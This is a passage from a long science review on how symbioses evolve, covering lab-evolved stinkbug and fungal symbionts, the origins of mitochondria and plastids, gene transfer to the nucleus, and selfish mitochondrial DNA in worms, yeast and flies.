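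In each generation, about 84 nymphs from sterilised eggs drank water containing the bacteria. The researchers chose one female from the survivors, dissected out her symbiotic organ, ground it up and fed part of it to the next batch of nymphs. They chose the first female to mature in some lines and the greenest in others. The nymphs always came from the same inbred stock, so only the bacteria could evolve. The work took almost two years, partly because lines often died out and the researchers had to restart them from frozen bacteria.

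The control lines did poorly almost throughout, but several hypermutating lines improved. In one line selected for colour, the share of nymphs reaching adulthood jumped in the seventh generation and stayed high. In another line, selected for speed, the share rose in the second generation. The bacteria in both lines became smaller, stopped swimming and grew more slowly in culture.

Each line had acquired a mutation in the same control system, which *E. coli* uses to switch to other foods when glucose runs out. One mutation disabled the gene *cyaA*, and the other changed a single amino acid in the protein made by *crp*. The system affects several hundred genes, so one mutation can have many effects. Hypermutating bacteria accumulate many mutations, and these two might not have caused the changes in the insects. Koga and colleagues therefore put each one into ordinary *E. coli*. Either mutation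 alone produced green insects and raised survival to about the level of the evolved lines, and reversing the *crp* mutation removed the benefit. The insect's natural symbiont has kept this control system intact, so it must help its host in some other way.

In the models in the previous section, a symbiont gives up some of its own growth to help its host, but that may not apply here. The improved bacteria grew more slowly in a flask but reached higher densities inside the insect than the original strains. A mutation that helps the host and also does well inside it can spread without selection between hosts having to overcome selection within them. The experiment therefore shows how easily help can arise, but it is a weak test of whether help survives when it reduces the symbiont's growth inside the host.

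Part of the benefit comes from nutrition. The stinkbug feeds on plants and depends on its bacteria for amino acids. Disabling *cyaA* reduces the activity of another gene, *tnaA*, whose enzyme breaks down the amino acid tryptophan. The insect then has more tryptophan and less indole, a toxic product of the breakdown. *Disruption of methionine synthesis repressor makes Escherichia coli mutualistic to host stinkbug* (Wang, Koga and colleagues, 2026) reports a second nutritional route. Insects with their natural symbiont had about ten times as much methionine, another amino acid, as insects with any of the *E. coli* strains, including the helpful ones. Deleting *metJ*, a gene that limits methionine production, from ordinary *E. coli* raised methionine levels, and more nymphs became adults.

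However, the adults were no larger or greener, and they laid about as few eggs as insects with other *E. coli* strains. Deleting both *metJ* and *tnaA* did not raise survival more than deleting either one alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two metabolic pathways interfere with each other. Each mutation fixes a particular shortage, so a few such changes may not make *E. coli* as good a partner as the natural symbiont.

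Cai, Moriyama and colleagues (2026), in *Symbiotic Escherichia coli strains can better colonize host stinkbugs*, measured how far the laboratory strains still fell short of natural symbionts. They compared two laboratory strains, the evolved strain from the colour line and an engineered strain lacking only *cyaA*, with five natural symbionts, the one from mainland Japan and four from the southwestern islands.

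| Bacterium | Nymphs reaching adulthood | Eggs per female in 30 days | Days from adulthood to first eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mainland symbiont | 72% | about 300 | 5–6 |
| Four island symbionts | 20–56% | about 200 | 8–10 |
| Evolved *E. coli* | 57% | under 100 | over 10 |
| *E. coli* lacking *cyaA* | 56% | under 100 | over 10 |
| Ordinary *E. coli* | 4% | under 100 | over 10 |

The laboratory strains matched the best island symbionts at bringing nymphs to adulthood, but their hosts laid fewer than half as many eggs. Koga and colleagues had selected for fast development and green colour, not for the number of eggs laid.

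Cai and colleagues then gave nymphs equal mixtures of two bacteria. The evolved *E. coli* displaced all four island symbionts and, in most insects, the mainland symbiont too. A smaller share of nymphs became adults when given both the mainland symbiont and the evolved strain than when given the mainland symbiont alone. The strain lacking only *cyaA* lost to the mainland symbiont by adulthood, so the evolved strain must owe some of its competitive ability to its other mutations. It had accumulated 37 substitutions and 3 deletions.

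Cai and colleagues describe the evolved strain as "cheater-like". The label fits only when the strain is compared with the natural symbiont, which it can replace, leaving the host worse off. The strain helps the insect far more than its ancestor did.

The researchers suggest that the natural symbiont competes poorly because it rarely meets rivals. Mothers pass it to their young in a nearly pure smear, so selection has favoured benefit to the host over the ability to fight off other bacteria. In the stinkbug *Riptortus pedestris*, which picks up its bacteria from the environment in every generation, the native strain usually outcompetes its rivals. If this is right, vertical transmission protects a partnership by keeping competitors out, but leaves it vulnerable if one gets in. The researchers call the idea speculative, and testing equal mixtures in drinking water probably overstates the intruder's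 advantage. In the wild, nymphs hatch on eggshells coated with the natural symbiont, so a stray bacterium would start with far fewer cells.

It is still unclear whether the insects benefit because they carry more bacteria or because the bacteria are more useful. Cai and colleagues found about a hundred times as many bacteria in adults carrying the *cyaA* mutant as in those with ordinary *E. coli*, but Wang and colleagues found no significant difference. Deleting *metJ* raised survival without a detectable rise in bacterial numbers, which favours the second explanation.

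### Bacteria injected into a fungus

Some strains of the fungus *Rhizopus microsporus* carry the bacterium *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica* inside their cells, while others carry no bacteria and resist infection. In *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi*, Giger, Ernst and colleagues (2024) bypassed this resistance by injecting bacteria into a young fungus. They softened the fungal wall with enzymes, then used high pressure to push 1 to 30 bacteria through a hollow probe with an opening less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide.

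Injected *E. coli* multiplied quickly and stayed in clumps. The fungus built cross-walls, called septa, around the crowded regions and grew normally elsewhere. The sealed compartments filled with bacteria and sometimes burst. In three tests that could have detected one infected spore in a million, the researchers found none, so the *E. coli* was not passed to the next generation. An immune response probably caused the walling-off. The response seems to depend on crowding, because the fungus did not consistently seal off *E. coli* at low density. Giger and colleagues suggest that a slower-growing strain might have had a better chance of reaching the spores.

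In a strain of the fungus that normally has no bacteria, however, *Mycetohabitans* spread through the fungal threads, apparently carried in part by the cell's own transport system, and provoked no septa. A few spores contained it, but in the first round only 6.3 per cent of infected spores germinated, compared with 63 per cent of uninfected ones.

The bacteria made a fluorescent protein, so a sorting machine could pick out infected spores. Giger and colleagues divided the infected spores from one injected fungus into ten lines, grew them, sorted the new spores and repeated this for seven rounds. They continued the three best lines, and a pool of the other seven, for three more rounds. By the tenth round, 75 per cent of infected spores germinated, about the same as uninfected ones. The share of all spores that were both infected and able to germinate had risen from 0.0006 per cent to an average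 of 14 per cent.

The researchers paired each evolved partner from the best line with the other's ancestor to find out which had changed. Three injections of the original bacterium into the evolved fungus gave 88 per cent germination on average, compared with 39 per cent for the two original partners. Sequencing revealed no mutations in the bacteria, but nine in the fungus had reached at least half of the sequenced copies in one of the lines, four of them in the best line. The evolved spores also carried fewer bacteria, and spores with fewer bacteria had germinated better in the original pairing. The fungus had adapted to an unchanged bacterium, partly by carrying less of it. Nobody has tested the fungal mutations one at a time, as Koga and colleagues did with *E. coli*, so their individual effects are unknown.

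The same laboratory obtained a different result with *Ralstonia pickettii*, a mostly free-living bacterium that could not enter the fungus unaided. Gassler, Giger and colleagues (2025), in *Induced endosymbiosis between a fungus and bacterium*, injected it into three fungi. Inside the fungi, it doubled about every 1.7 hours, as fast as in culture. For each injection, they divided the infected spores into a more heavily infected half and a less heavily infected half, and kept one line from each. They ran all six lines for five rounds and continued the two from one injection to round 20.

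Germination of infected spores started between 3 and 11 per cent, rose sharply by the second round and then levelled off. Bacterial density remained extremely high, reaching a hundred times that of *Mycetohabitans* or more. In the lightly infected line that ran for 20 rounds, spores that germinated late in the experiment carried about twice as many bacteria as those that germinated in round 2. The sorting may have allowed this, because "lightly infected" meant the lower half of the bacterial loads among that round's infected spores.

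The fungus's gene activity also changed. In round 10, 1,777 genes differed in activity from the uninjected strain, compared with 868 in round 20. By then, many genes for rebuilding the cell wall, which other *Rhizopus* strains activate against bacteria, had returned to near-normal levels. Gassler and colleagues conclude that the fungus had shifted from fighting the bacteria to tolerating them, and that the relationship had moved from antagonism toward commensalism, in which one partner lives in the other without helping or harming it.

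The shift toward tolerance is plausible, but "commensalism" understates the harm to the fungus. In one test of round 20 spores, 42 per cent of infected spores germinated, compared with 67 per cent of uninfected ones. After 28 days of starvation, 1 of 288 infected spores germinated, compared with 93 of 288 uninfected ones. Infected fungi in round 20 also took about 112 minutes to double in size, compared with 98 minutes for the uninjected strain. The comparison of gene activity covers only one injection, and round 10 fell in a slump during which even uninfected spores germinated poorly. Some of the change by round 20 may therefore be recovery from that slump rather than a steady relaxation of defences.

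### When the experimenter chooses the parents

In the stinkbug lines, one female supplied all the bacteria for the next generation, and bacteria in every other insect left no descendants, however fast they had multiplied. That is probably much stronger selection between hosts than most wild populations experience. The researchers also selected only for what they measured. They moved the bacteria by hand to nymphs from other mothers, so a strain that made its host green but sterile would still have been passed on. Wild bacteria that travel on eggs are passed on only if their host reproduces.

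In the fungus experiment, the sorting machine removed competition from uninfected spores. When Giger and colleagues stopped sorting, infected spores from the original pairing fell below 1 in 100,000 within one round, while those from the evolved pairing took four or five rounds to become that rare. Ten rounds of selection had made the bacterium much less harmful to the fungus, but carrying it was still a disadvantage. *Mycetohabitans* makes a toxin, rhizoxin, that protects its natural hosts from amoebae and nematodes, and all ten lines contained it. The culture plates had no predators, so the experiment could not show whether this protection would have outweighed the harm.

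These experiments are good at establishing causes. Koga and colleagues could move one mutation into a fresh strain, and Giger and colleagues could pair an evolved fungus with an ancestral bacterium, because they had kept the ancestors. Nobody can do this with aphids and *Buchnera*. The experiments are less informative about how often or how fast partnerships arise in nature. The stinkbug lines improved within months only with a raised mutation rate, and researchers had to inject the bacteria into the fungus with a needle. Wild populations have ordinary mutation rates but vastly more hosts and time.

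Natural symbioses also have no sorting machine, so something else must keep uninfected hosts from taking over. In the fungal strains that naturally carry *Mycetohabitans*, the fungus cannot form asexual spores without the bacterium, so a lineage that loses it leaves none. This dependence permanently selects against uninfected hosts, as the sorter did for ten rounds. The injected strain could still make spores without the bacterium at the end of the experiment, and how the natural strains lost that ability is unknown.

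## How mitochondria and other organelles lost their independence

The bacterium that some *Rhizopus* strains need to make spores can still grow by itself in a dish, but mitochondria and plastids, which also descend from free-living bacteria, cannot. Mitochondria carry out the last stages of releasing energy from food. Plastids, which include chloroplasts, carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae. Both have lived inside other cells for more than a billion years and have become organelles, the specialised compartments of a cell.

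Most biologists draw the line between an endosymbiont and an organelle at protein import, the uptake of proteins encoded by genes in the host's nucleus. *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* (Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues, 2024) reports that mitochondrial genomes encode at most 66 proteins and plastid genomes at most 240. Human mitochondria keep 37 genes, of which 13 encode proteins and the rest encode RNA that helps to make those proteins. They contain more than a thousand kinds of protein, so genes in the nucleus encode nearly all of them.

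### Prey, parasite, trading partner or livestock

All living eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, descend from an ancestor that already had mitochondria, and no earlier stage survives. The host, the cell in which the bacterial ancestor of mitochondria came to live, was probably an archaeon or a descendant of one. Archaea are single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria but belong to a separate branch of life. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* (Zachar and Boza, 2020) compares several accounts of how the host and the bacterium met and finds no direct evidence for any of them.

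The bacterium may have been prey that survived being eaten. This requires a host that could engulf other cells, and only eukaryotes are known to do so. The ability goes back at least to their last common ancestor, but nobody knows whether it came before mitochondria or after. The account fits plastids better, because their host was already a eukaryote when it took in a cyanobacterium, a bacterium that photosynthesises. (*Plant plastids* also describes a model in which a second bacterium, *Chlamydia*, entered at the same time and later disappeared.)

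The ancestor of mitochondria could have been a parasite that forced its way into the host cell, so the host would not have needed to engulf it. Lynch and colleagues consider this possible because mitochondria are related to bacteria that cause disease from inside cells. But biologists still dispute how close the relationship is, and those bacteria could have become parasites after the two lineages separated.

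Other accounts begin with trade. In the hydrogen hypothesis, which William Martin and Miklós Müller proposed in 1998, the bacterium released hydrogen as waste and the host lived on it. Some evidence comes from the Asgard archaea, the host's closest known relatives. The first ones grown in culture depend on similar exchanges with other microbes. But trading partners can live side by side without either entering the other, and Zachar and Boza point out that a partner can abandon the exchange if it can get the same substance elsewhere.

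The host may also have farmed the bacterium. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* can carry food bacteria with its spores and grow more of them where the spores land. A host that kept some of its prey alive and harvested them would be farming similarly, and the prey would benefit if they could not have survived outside. Farming could therefore have developed from predation, and the two accounts may describe successive stages.

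Zachar and Boza favour the view that mitochondria began with exploitation, by either the host or the bacterium, because some endosymbioses are known to have evolved from exploitation and none from mutual trade. This gives their view some support, but nearly all the known cases have eukaryotic hosts, so they may not apply if the host of the mitochondrion was not yet a eukaryote. Their warning against inferring how the relationship began from how it works now is stronger, because more than a billion years of evolution could have produced the present relationship from any of these beginnings.

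### Whether the mitochondrion brought an energy gain

Many biologists think that mitochondria made complex cells possible by supplying more energy. Nick Lane and William Martin's *The energetics of genome complexity* (2010) gives the best-known version of this argument. Bacteria that respire make ATP, the molecule that powers most processes in a cell, at their cell membrane. If a bacterium became ten times as long, wide and deep, its membrane would grow a hundredfold and its volume a thousandfold. Some giant bacteria cope by keeping thousands of complete copies of their genome near the membrane, which takes a lot of energy. Mitochondria instead pack the membrane inside the cell, and each needs only a small genome. Lane and Martin calculated that this allowed a 200,000-fold increase in the number of genes a cell could express.

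Michael Lynch and Georgi Marinov reached the opposite conclusion in *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* (2017). They found that the energy a cell uses rises with its volume from bacteria to eukaryotes, with no jump where mitochondria appear. Eukaryotes were no more efficient than bacteria, and they also had to use energy to build mitochondrial membranes. In earlier work, they had found that an extra gene uses a smaller share of a larger cell's energy. On this view, energy limits did not keep bacterial genomes small.

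The two sides partly disagree about what to measure. Lane and Martin compare energy per gene, which is high in eukaryotes largely because their cells are big. That does not establish that mitochondria made the cells big. But a smooth trend across living species does not show that large cells could manage without mitochondria, since nearly all the large cells in the comparison have them.

Paul Schavemaker and Sergio Muñoz-Gómez addressed this second problem in 2022 by modelling cells that respire only at their surface. Such cells had enough membrane at volumes up to about 1,000 cubic micrometres, a range that probably includes the first eukaryotes, but larger, fast-dividing cells ran short. Mitochondria therefore plausibly gave later eukaryotes an energy gain, but it is doubtful that the partnership began for that reason. The host could also have become dependent without gaining any energy.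 Lynch and colleagues note that once ATP production had moved from the cell's own membrane to the mitochondrion, and mitochondrial genes had moved to the nucleus, neither partner could do without the other.

### How a gene moves to the nucleus

Organelle gene transfer begins when an organelle breaks open and some of its DNA escapes. A fragment may enter the nucleus, where enzymes that repair broken chromosomes can insert it into a break. A gene on the fragment is usually silent at first, because it lacks a promoter that works in the nucleus. A promoter is a stretch of DNA where the cell starts reading a gene. The transferred gene also needs a sequence that marks where its message ends.

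For its protein to work in the organelle, the gene must also acquire a targeting signal. In most mitochondrial and plastid proteins, this is a short extra segment at the front end called a transit peptide. The cell makes the protein outside the organelle, helper molecules guide it to the surface, and receptors there recognise the transit peptide and pass the protein into channels through the membranes. Bacterial channels for exporting proteins do not simply run in reverse, so the import machinery had to evolve. The cell needs the organelle's copy of the gene until all this works, after which mutations can destroy that copy without harm.

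In 2003, two teams measured how often genes move from chloroplasts to the nucleus in tobacco. One, in Adelaide, gave chloroplasts a gene for resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin that was built to work only in the nucleus, so seedlings would be resistant only if the gene had moved there. The team used pollen from these plants to fertilise ordinary ones and tested about 250,000 seedlings. Sixteen were resistant, each through a separate transfer, which is about one transfer for every 16,000 pollen grains. The other team, in Germany, found about one transfer for every 5 million leaf cells. Later work found that transfer is at least 15 times as frequent in pollen as in the female germline, probably because plastids break down as pollen develops.

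In *Suppression of plastid-to-nucleus gene transfer by DNA double-strand break repair* (2025), Gonzalez-Duran, Kroop and colleagues showed that the leaf figure of one in 5 million depends on how long the experiment runs. They kept more than 20,000 pieces of leaf on kanamycin for about 120 days, and the number of transfers rose steadily throughout. The leaf figure came from a 60-day test, so it counts only the transfers detected by then.

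The researchers also disabled one or the other of two pathways that repair broken chromosomes. Transfers became more frequent in leaves and 5 to 20 times as frequent in pollen. With one pathway disabled, breaks stay open longer, which gives the other pathway more time to insert stray DNA. About as much chloroplast DNA seemed to reach the nucleus in the altered plants as in normal ones, but more of it stayed.

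All these figures overstate how easily a working gene moves, because the resistance gene already had a nuclear promoter. Researchers also tested whether a gene without one could become active, using a second resistance gene that had a chloroplast promoter and had moved to the nucleus alongside the first. In most plants it was silent. When a DNA rearrangement activated it, it always used the promoter that the researchers had supplied for the first gene, never one of tobacco's own. In two lines it worked at once, probably because there were many copies and the chloroplast promoter is weakly active in the nucleus. *Instability of Plastid DNA in the Nuclear Genome* (Sheppard and Timmis, 2009) also found that about half of new inserts were prone to deletion within a generation.

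Successful gene transfers to the nucleus are rare, but many have accumulated over a billion years. Sheppard and Timmis cite an estimate that about 4,500 nuclear genes in the small plant *Arabidopsis*, or 18 per cent, came from the ancestor of plastids. Many of the proteins they encode now work outside the plastids. However, much of the plastid's original genome never moved to the nucleus. *Patterns of Genomic Integration of Nuclear Chloroplast DNA Fragments in Plant Species* compares about 100 protein-coding genes in chloroplasts with more than 5,000 in cyanobacteria, and attributes most of the difference to the loss of genes that duplicated what the nucleus already provided.

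### Why transfer runs mostly one way, and why it stops

A cell usually has many organelles and one nucleus. It can survive a burst chloroplast but not a burst nucleus, so DNA escapes from organelles far more often than from the nucleus. *Nuclear Integrants of Organellar DNA Contribute to Genome Structure and Evolution* reports that DNA transfer to the nucleus is more frequent in cells with more organelles.

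According to *Horizontal Gene Transfer Involving Chloroplasts*, plastids strongly resist incoming DNA, whereas mitochondria have efficient ways of taking it up. The mitochondria of most seed plants contain sequences from both the nucleus and the plastids, so DNA does not move only from the organelles to the nucleus.

Selection can also favour moving genes to the nucleus. Genes there recombine during sexual reproduction, whereas genes in small asexual populations, such as those inside a host, tend to accumulate harmful mutations. Keeping a gene in the nucleus may take less energy than keeping a copy in every organelle. Once the organelle has lost its copy, the gene could return only if its DNA entered an organelle, acquired the right control sequences and spread through all the organelles in a lineage of cells.

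The biochemist John Allen proposed that organelles keep some genes because those genes must stay close to the machinery they encode. Respiration and photosynthesis pass electrons along chains of proteins, and an imbalance in the chain can damage the organelle. An organelle with its own genes can respond by making more of the protein it lacks. If the gene were in the nucleus, the protein would go to every organelle, including those that did not need it. Most of the proteins that mitochondria still encode do belong to these chains, and mitochondria that no longer respire have usually lost their whole genome.

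According to a rival account, organelles keep some genes because the proteins they encode are hard to import. Many of the remaining genes encode water-repelling membrane proteins, which may clump or end up in the wrong membrane if the cell makes them outside the organelle. This does not explain every case. Plant cells import some water-repelling proteins into their organelles, and the chloroplasts of most plants still encode the large subunit of Rubisco, a water-soluble enzyme that captures carbon dioxide.

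Iain Johnston and Ben Williams (2016) compared more than 2,000 mitochondrial genomes and found some support for both accounts. Mitochondria tended to keep genes for proteins at the core of the electron chain, as Allen's idea predicts, and genes for water-repelling proteins. They also tended to keep genes rich in the DNA letters G and C, which neither account predicts. A further obstacle in animals is that their mitochondria read one three-letter sequence as an amino acid where the nucleus reads it as a stop signal, so a gene that moved to the nucleus today would usually produce a truncated protein.

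### Younger organelles

Most of these changes in mitochondria and plastids happened too long ago to reconstruct in order. Two younger cases show more of the process. The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* has two photosynthetic compartments called chromatophores, which descend from a different cyanobacterium than plastids do. When the amoeba divides, each daughter cell receives one. The marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* contains a single nitroplast, which turns nitrogen gas into a form the cell can use. In *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga* (2024), Coale, Loconte and colleagues found that the nitroplast divides in step with the rest of the cell and imports proteins from the host.

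Two other single-celled hosts control their bacteria closely but seem to send them few proteins. *Angomonas deanei* lives in insect guts and has one bacterium, which divides just before the host does. The alga *Epithemia* carries nitrogen-fixing bacteria called spheroid bodies. The figures below come from the review by Sørensen and colleagues.

| Compartment | Age in millions of years | Genome in millions of DNA letters | Copies per cell | Host proteins found in or on it | Its genes now working in the nucleus |
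|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Paulinella* chromatophore | 90–140 | 1.0 | 2 | hundreds | about 60 |
| Nitroplast | about 91 | 1.4 | 1 | more than 350 | none found |
| *Angomonas* bacterium | 40–120 | 0.8 | 1 | 7 | at least 1 |
| *Epithemia* spheroid body | 12–35 | 2.5–3.0 | 2–16 | 6 | none found |

In *Paulinella*, the imported proteins include enzymes that copy and join DNA, and others that probably regulate chromatophore genes. Sørensen and colleagues conclude that the host has gained control over the copying of chromatophore DNA. Some imported proteins combine with parts the chromatophore still makes to form larger structures.

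The nitroplast depends more on its host alga than the alga depends on it. It has lost the genes for capturing carbon, so it relies on the alga for organic carbon and supplies nitrogen in return. It has also lost the gene for an enzyme that bacteria use to start making proteins, and imports what is probably the alga's replacement. The nitroplast has never been grown alone, but the alga can lose its nitroplast in culture when researchers supply nitrogen in another form.

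Each of these organelles evolved its own way of importing proteins. In *Paulinella*, the proteins seem to pass through the compartments the cell uses for secretion. About 62 per cent of the host proteins found in the nitroplast have an extra segment at the back end, rather than the front, that probably serves as a targeting signal. Protein import is evidently hard to evolve, but it did not depend on a single unlikely event.

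### Whether gene transfer caused subordination

A common explanation is that hosts gained control of their endosymbionts mainly through gene transfer. *Evolution of molecular communication in the permanent Azolla symbiosis* describes the suggestion that large-scale transfer drove the host's increasing control. If this were generally true, hosts that acquired few or no working genes from their symbionts should have little control over them.

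The nitroplast is the clearest counterexample. Its host controls when it divides and supplies hundreds of its proteins, yet researchers have found no nitroplast genes in the host's nucleus. In *Epithemia*, DNA from the spheroid bodies has reached the nucleus without producing any known working gene, yet the host seems to regulate how many spheroid bodies it has. *Paulinella* acquired about 60 genes from the chromatophore, but it acquired about 170 from other bacteria, and most of the proteins imported into the chromatophore come from the host's own genes. Legumes control their root bacteria with hundreds of small proteins of their own, although the bacteria keep the genes they need to live in soil.

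Sørensen and colleagues propose that a host first gains control by sending in a few proteins that affect the symbiont's growth or division. In *Angomonas*, three of the seven host proteins known to be sent to the bacterium gather where it divides, and two of them resemble proteins that help to divide mitochondria or plastids. Later, the host happens to send in a protein that does the same job as one of the symbiont's own. The symbiont's own gene can then decay, leaving the symbiont dependent on the imported protein. Once the host has evolved a general targeting signal, hundreds of proteins can follow, wherever their genes came from.

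There is strong evidence that gene transfer is unnecessary, but the evidence for this order is weaker because it comes from comparing species that may not be on the same evolutionary path. The *Angomonas* bacterium may be as old as the nitroplast, so importing only a few proteins is not necessarily an early stage. Researchers may also have missed some imported proteins. In *Epithemia*, they detected only 6.5 per cent of the proteins that the host's nucleus is predicted to encode. In mitochondria, control and gene transfer both predate the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes, so comparing living species may never reveal which came first.

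Gene transfer can still strengthen control by changing which mutations selection favours. If the gene for a DNA-copying enzyme is in the organelle, a mutation that speeds up copying can spread within the cell because the organelles that carry it multiply faster. If the gene is in the nucleus, every organelle in the cell receives the same enzyme, so the mutation gives no organelle an advantage and spreads only if it helps the whole cell reproduce. In humans, the gene for the enzyme that copies mitochondrial DNA is in the nucleus. The same reasoning applies to any imported protein, even one whose gene never belonged to the symbiont.

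The number of copies also matters. A newly divided *Braarudosphaera* cell has one nitroplast, so a fast-copying variant has no others to displace. Most animal cells contain hundreds or thousands of copies of mitochondrial DNA. Although nuclear genes encode the enzymes that copy this DNA, the cell can copy some variants more often than others, so some still spread even though they harm the host.

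## Mitochondrial genes that spread at the host's expense

A mitochondrial genome that the cell copies more often than the others can spread even if it has lost a gene the cell needs for respiration. The loss has little effect at first because the intact copies still supply the missing protein. Large deletions often begin to impair the cell only when about 60 per cent of the copies carry them.

### Deletions that spread inside worms

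The best-known example of selfish mitochondrial DNA is *uaDf5*, a mitochondrial genome found in laboratory populations of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. It has lost almost a quarter of its sequence, including all or part of four genes for respiratory proteins. It still makes up about 60 per cent of its carriers' mitochondrial DNA and has persisted for more than 100 generations. In *Nutrient status shapes selfish mitochondrial genome dynamics across different levels of selection*, Gitschlag, Tate and Patel (2020) measured selection within and between worms separately to find out why *uaDf5* neither takes over nor disappears.

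To measure selection within worms, the researchers followed 30 mothers and their young, keeping each family apart so that worms from different families did not compete. The deletion's share fell between mother and embryo, then rose as the young grew, and the adult offspring had a higher share on average than their mothers. This gain was smaller in families that started with more of the deletion, and vanished at around 75 to 80 per cent. To measure selection between worms, they put carriers and ordinary worms on the same plates. Carriers use less oxygen, develop more slowly and have fewer viable young. They declined over ten generations in all eight mixed populations. In populations made up only of carriers, the deletion stayed near 60 per cent, seemingly because its gains within worms balance its losses from selection between them.

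Food affected both levels. Gitschlag and colleagues gave some worms a normal amount of dead bacteria and others a hundredth as much. On the normal diet, the deletion's share dipped in embryos and recovered as the worms grew. On the scarce diet, its share stayed level, and adults carried less of it than well-fed adults did. Well-fed worms make more mitochondrial DNA in the tissue that produces eggs, which gives the deletion more opportunity to multiply.

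Worms lacking DAF-16, a protein that switches on genes for coping with stress, still made more mitochondrial DNA when well fed, but this extra copying did not increase the deletion's share. DAF-16 also protected the deletion from selection between worms, since scarce food strengthened selection against carriers only when the protein was missing. A host's ability to cope with hardship can therefore help harmful mitochondrial DNA persist.

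*uaDf5* first appeared in worms treated with a DNA-damaging chemical, so it might not be typical, but similar deletions also arise without such treatment. In *Friend turned foe*, Sequeira, O’Keefe and colleagues (2024) studied one that appeared during a long laboratory experiment and reached 82 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA in one line. They bred it into ordinary worms to separate its effects from those of other mutations. Carriers produced 64 per cent fewer offspring, and their fitness in competition with ordinary worms was 41 per cent lower. After seven generations, the researchers found no carriers in four of six mixed populations.

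They then removed competition between worms by keeping 15 lines in which a single worm founded each new generation. The lines began with the offspring of one worm that had the deletion in 34 per cent of its mitochondrial DNA. The deletion's average share rose to 56 per cent by the fifth generation and 77 per cent by the tenth. Chance alone would have raised the share in some lines and lowered it in others, without moving the average much.

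Dubie, Caraway and colleagues (2019), in *The conflict within*, found the same pattern in another spontaneous deletion, which became more common when one worm founded each generation and slowly declined in large populations. The deletion had reached 96 per cent in one line and cut competitive fitness by 52 per cent. Dubie, Katju and Bergthorsson (2024), in *Dissecting the sequential evolution of a selfish mitochondrial genome in Caenorhabditis elegans*, report that this genome acquired three more mutations during the original experiment. Harmful mutations can spread simply because they share a molecule with one that speeds up copying, as *Selfish mutations promote age-associated erosion of mtDNA integrity in mammals* found in the cells of ageing mammals.

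Wild worms carry such genomes too, though apparently not often. Schifano, Bergthorsson and Katju (2025), in *Mutational biases and selection in mitochondrial genomes*, searched 531 genetically distinct wild strains of *C. elegans* and found six with large deletions and two with large duplications. The altered genomes made up 4 to 79 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA in these strains. A survey like this cannot show whether the altered genomes have a copying advantage, but several are too common within their hosts to be recent mutations that selection has not yet acted on.

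### Population size and the copying advantage

Baker's yeast can live without respiration by fermenting sugar, so cells with badly damaged mitochondrial DNA survive. They grow slowly and form small colonies called petites. In a 2002 experiment, researchers made yeast cells that contained both intact and defective mitochondrial genomes and grew them in populations of different sizes. The defective genomes took over only in small populations. In large ones, cells that could respire outgrew the others. As a control, they tracked mitochondrial mutations that confer antibiotic resistance, which showed no trend at any population size.

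In *Selfish Mitochondrial DNA Proliferates and Diversifies in Small, but not Large Experimental Populations*, Phillips, Coleman-Hulbert and colleagues (2015) ran a similar test in *Caenorhabditis briggsae*, a relative of *C. elegans*. Many wild *C. briggsae* strains carry a selfish deletion. The team kept 120 lines at sizes of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 worms for up to 50 generations. Deletions accumulated to high levels mainly in the smallest populations, and new ones persisted almost exclusively there. In some lines of 1,000 worms, the deletion became rarer. This agrees with the model by Lynch and colleagues, in which selection between hosts fails when there are too few hosts.

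Some strains also have a partial defence in the mitochondrial genome. The deletion forms between two matching stretches of DNA. In these strains, the stretches differ by two letters, which seems to make the deletion less likely.

Why defective genomes outcompete normal ones inside cells remains unresolved, according to *Inferring accumulation times of mitochondrial DNA deletion mutants from cross-sectional single-cell data*. One idea is that deletions shorten the genome, so it takes less time to copy. Another is that the host causes the problem by responding to poor respiration with more mitochondrial DNA, including the defective kind. Worms with the deletion that Sequeira and colleagues studied had about a third more mitochondrial DNA than ordinary worms.

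Evidence from yeast counts against length as a general explanation. Kashko, Muravyov and colleagues (2025), in *Inheritance bias of deletion-harbouring mtDNA in yeast*, crossed 22 petite strains with normal yeast. Yeast offspring inherit mitochondrial DNA from both parents, and between 19 and 90 per cent of them were petites, depending on the strain. Strains with more mitochondrial DNA per cell produced more petite offspring, but the length of the remaining genome made no detectable difference. In simulations, a higher starting copy number could not fully explain the results unless the defective genomes also had an advantage within the mixed cells.

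A case in fruit flies traces the copying advantage to the mitochondrial genome's non-coding region, which contains the starting points for copying. Klucnika and Ma (2019), in *A battle for transmission*, describe a mitochondrial genome with a mutation that kills flies in warm conditions. In flies that also carried a closely related intact genome, the mutant genome dwindled and disappeared. In flies that carried a more distantly related genome with a working copy of the mutated gene, the mutant rose from about 20 to 90 per cent in four generations, and most of the fly lines died out. In a few lines, the two genomes recombined into one with the working gene and the mutant's non-coding region. This new genome quickly took over, and the flies became healthier. The harmful mutation had therefore spread because it was in the same genome as the advantageous non-coding region.

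### One parent and few founders

In most animals, only the mother passes on mitochondria. Stewart and Larsson (2014), in *Keeping mtDNA in Shape between Generations*, list the destruction of sperm mitochondria among the mechanisms animals have conserved. One-parent inheritance keeps a defective genome from spreading through mating beyond the female line in which it arose. The genome can take over that line, but it usually disappears if the line dies out. *Rapid evolution of cheating mitochondrial genomes in small yeast populations* (2013) reports that when researchers forced yeast, which lack this barrier, to outcross, cheating genomes evolved even though repeated bottlenecks limited the supply of mutations.

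That does not prove that one-parent inheritance evolved to stop defectors. *Selection against Heteroplasmy Explains the Evolution of Uniparental Inheritance of Mitochondria* notes that in earlier models, one-parent inheritance could not replace two-parent inheritance under realistic assumptions. It proposes instead that one-parent inheritance evolved because mixing different mitochondrial genomes is itself harmful.

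A second restraint is the bottleneck in the female germline, the line of cells that gives rise to eggs. Suppose that a fraction h of a mother's mitochondrial genomes are mutant, and that each of her offspring descends from N genomes drawn at random. In the simplest model that Wolff, White and colleagues (2011), in *The Strength and Timing of the Mitochondrial Bottleneck in Salmon*, describe, the mutant share among her offspring averages h, with a standard deviation of

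√(h(1 − h)/N).

If half of the mother's genomes are mutant, the number of founders makes a large difference:

| Founders N | Standard deviation among offspring | Offspring with at least 70 per cent mutant genomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 points | 17% |
| 30 | 9 points | 2% |
| 100 | 5 points | 0.004% |
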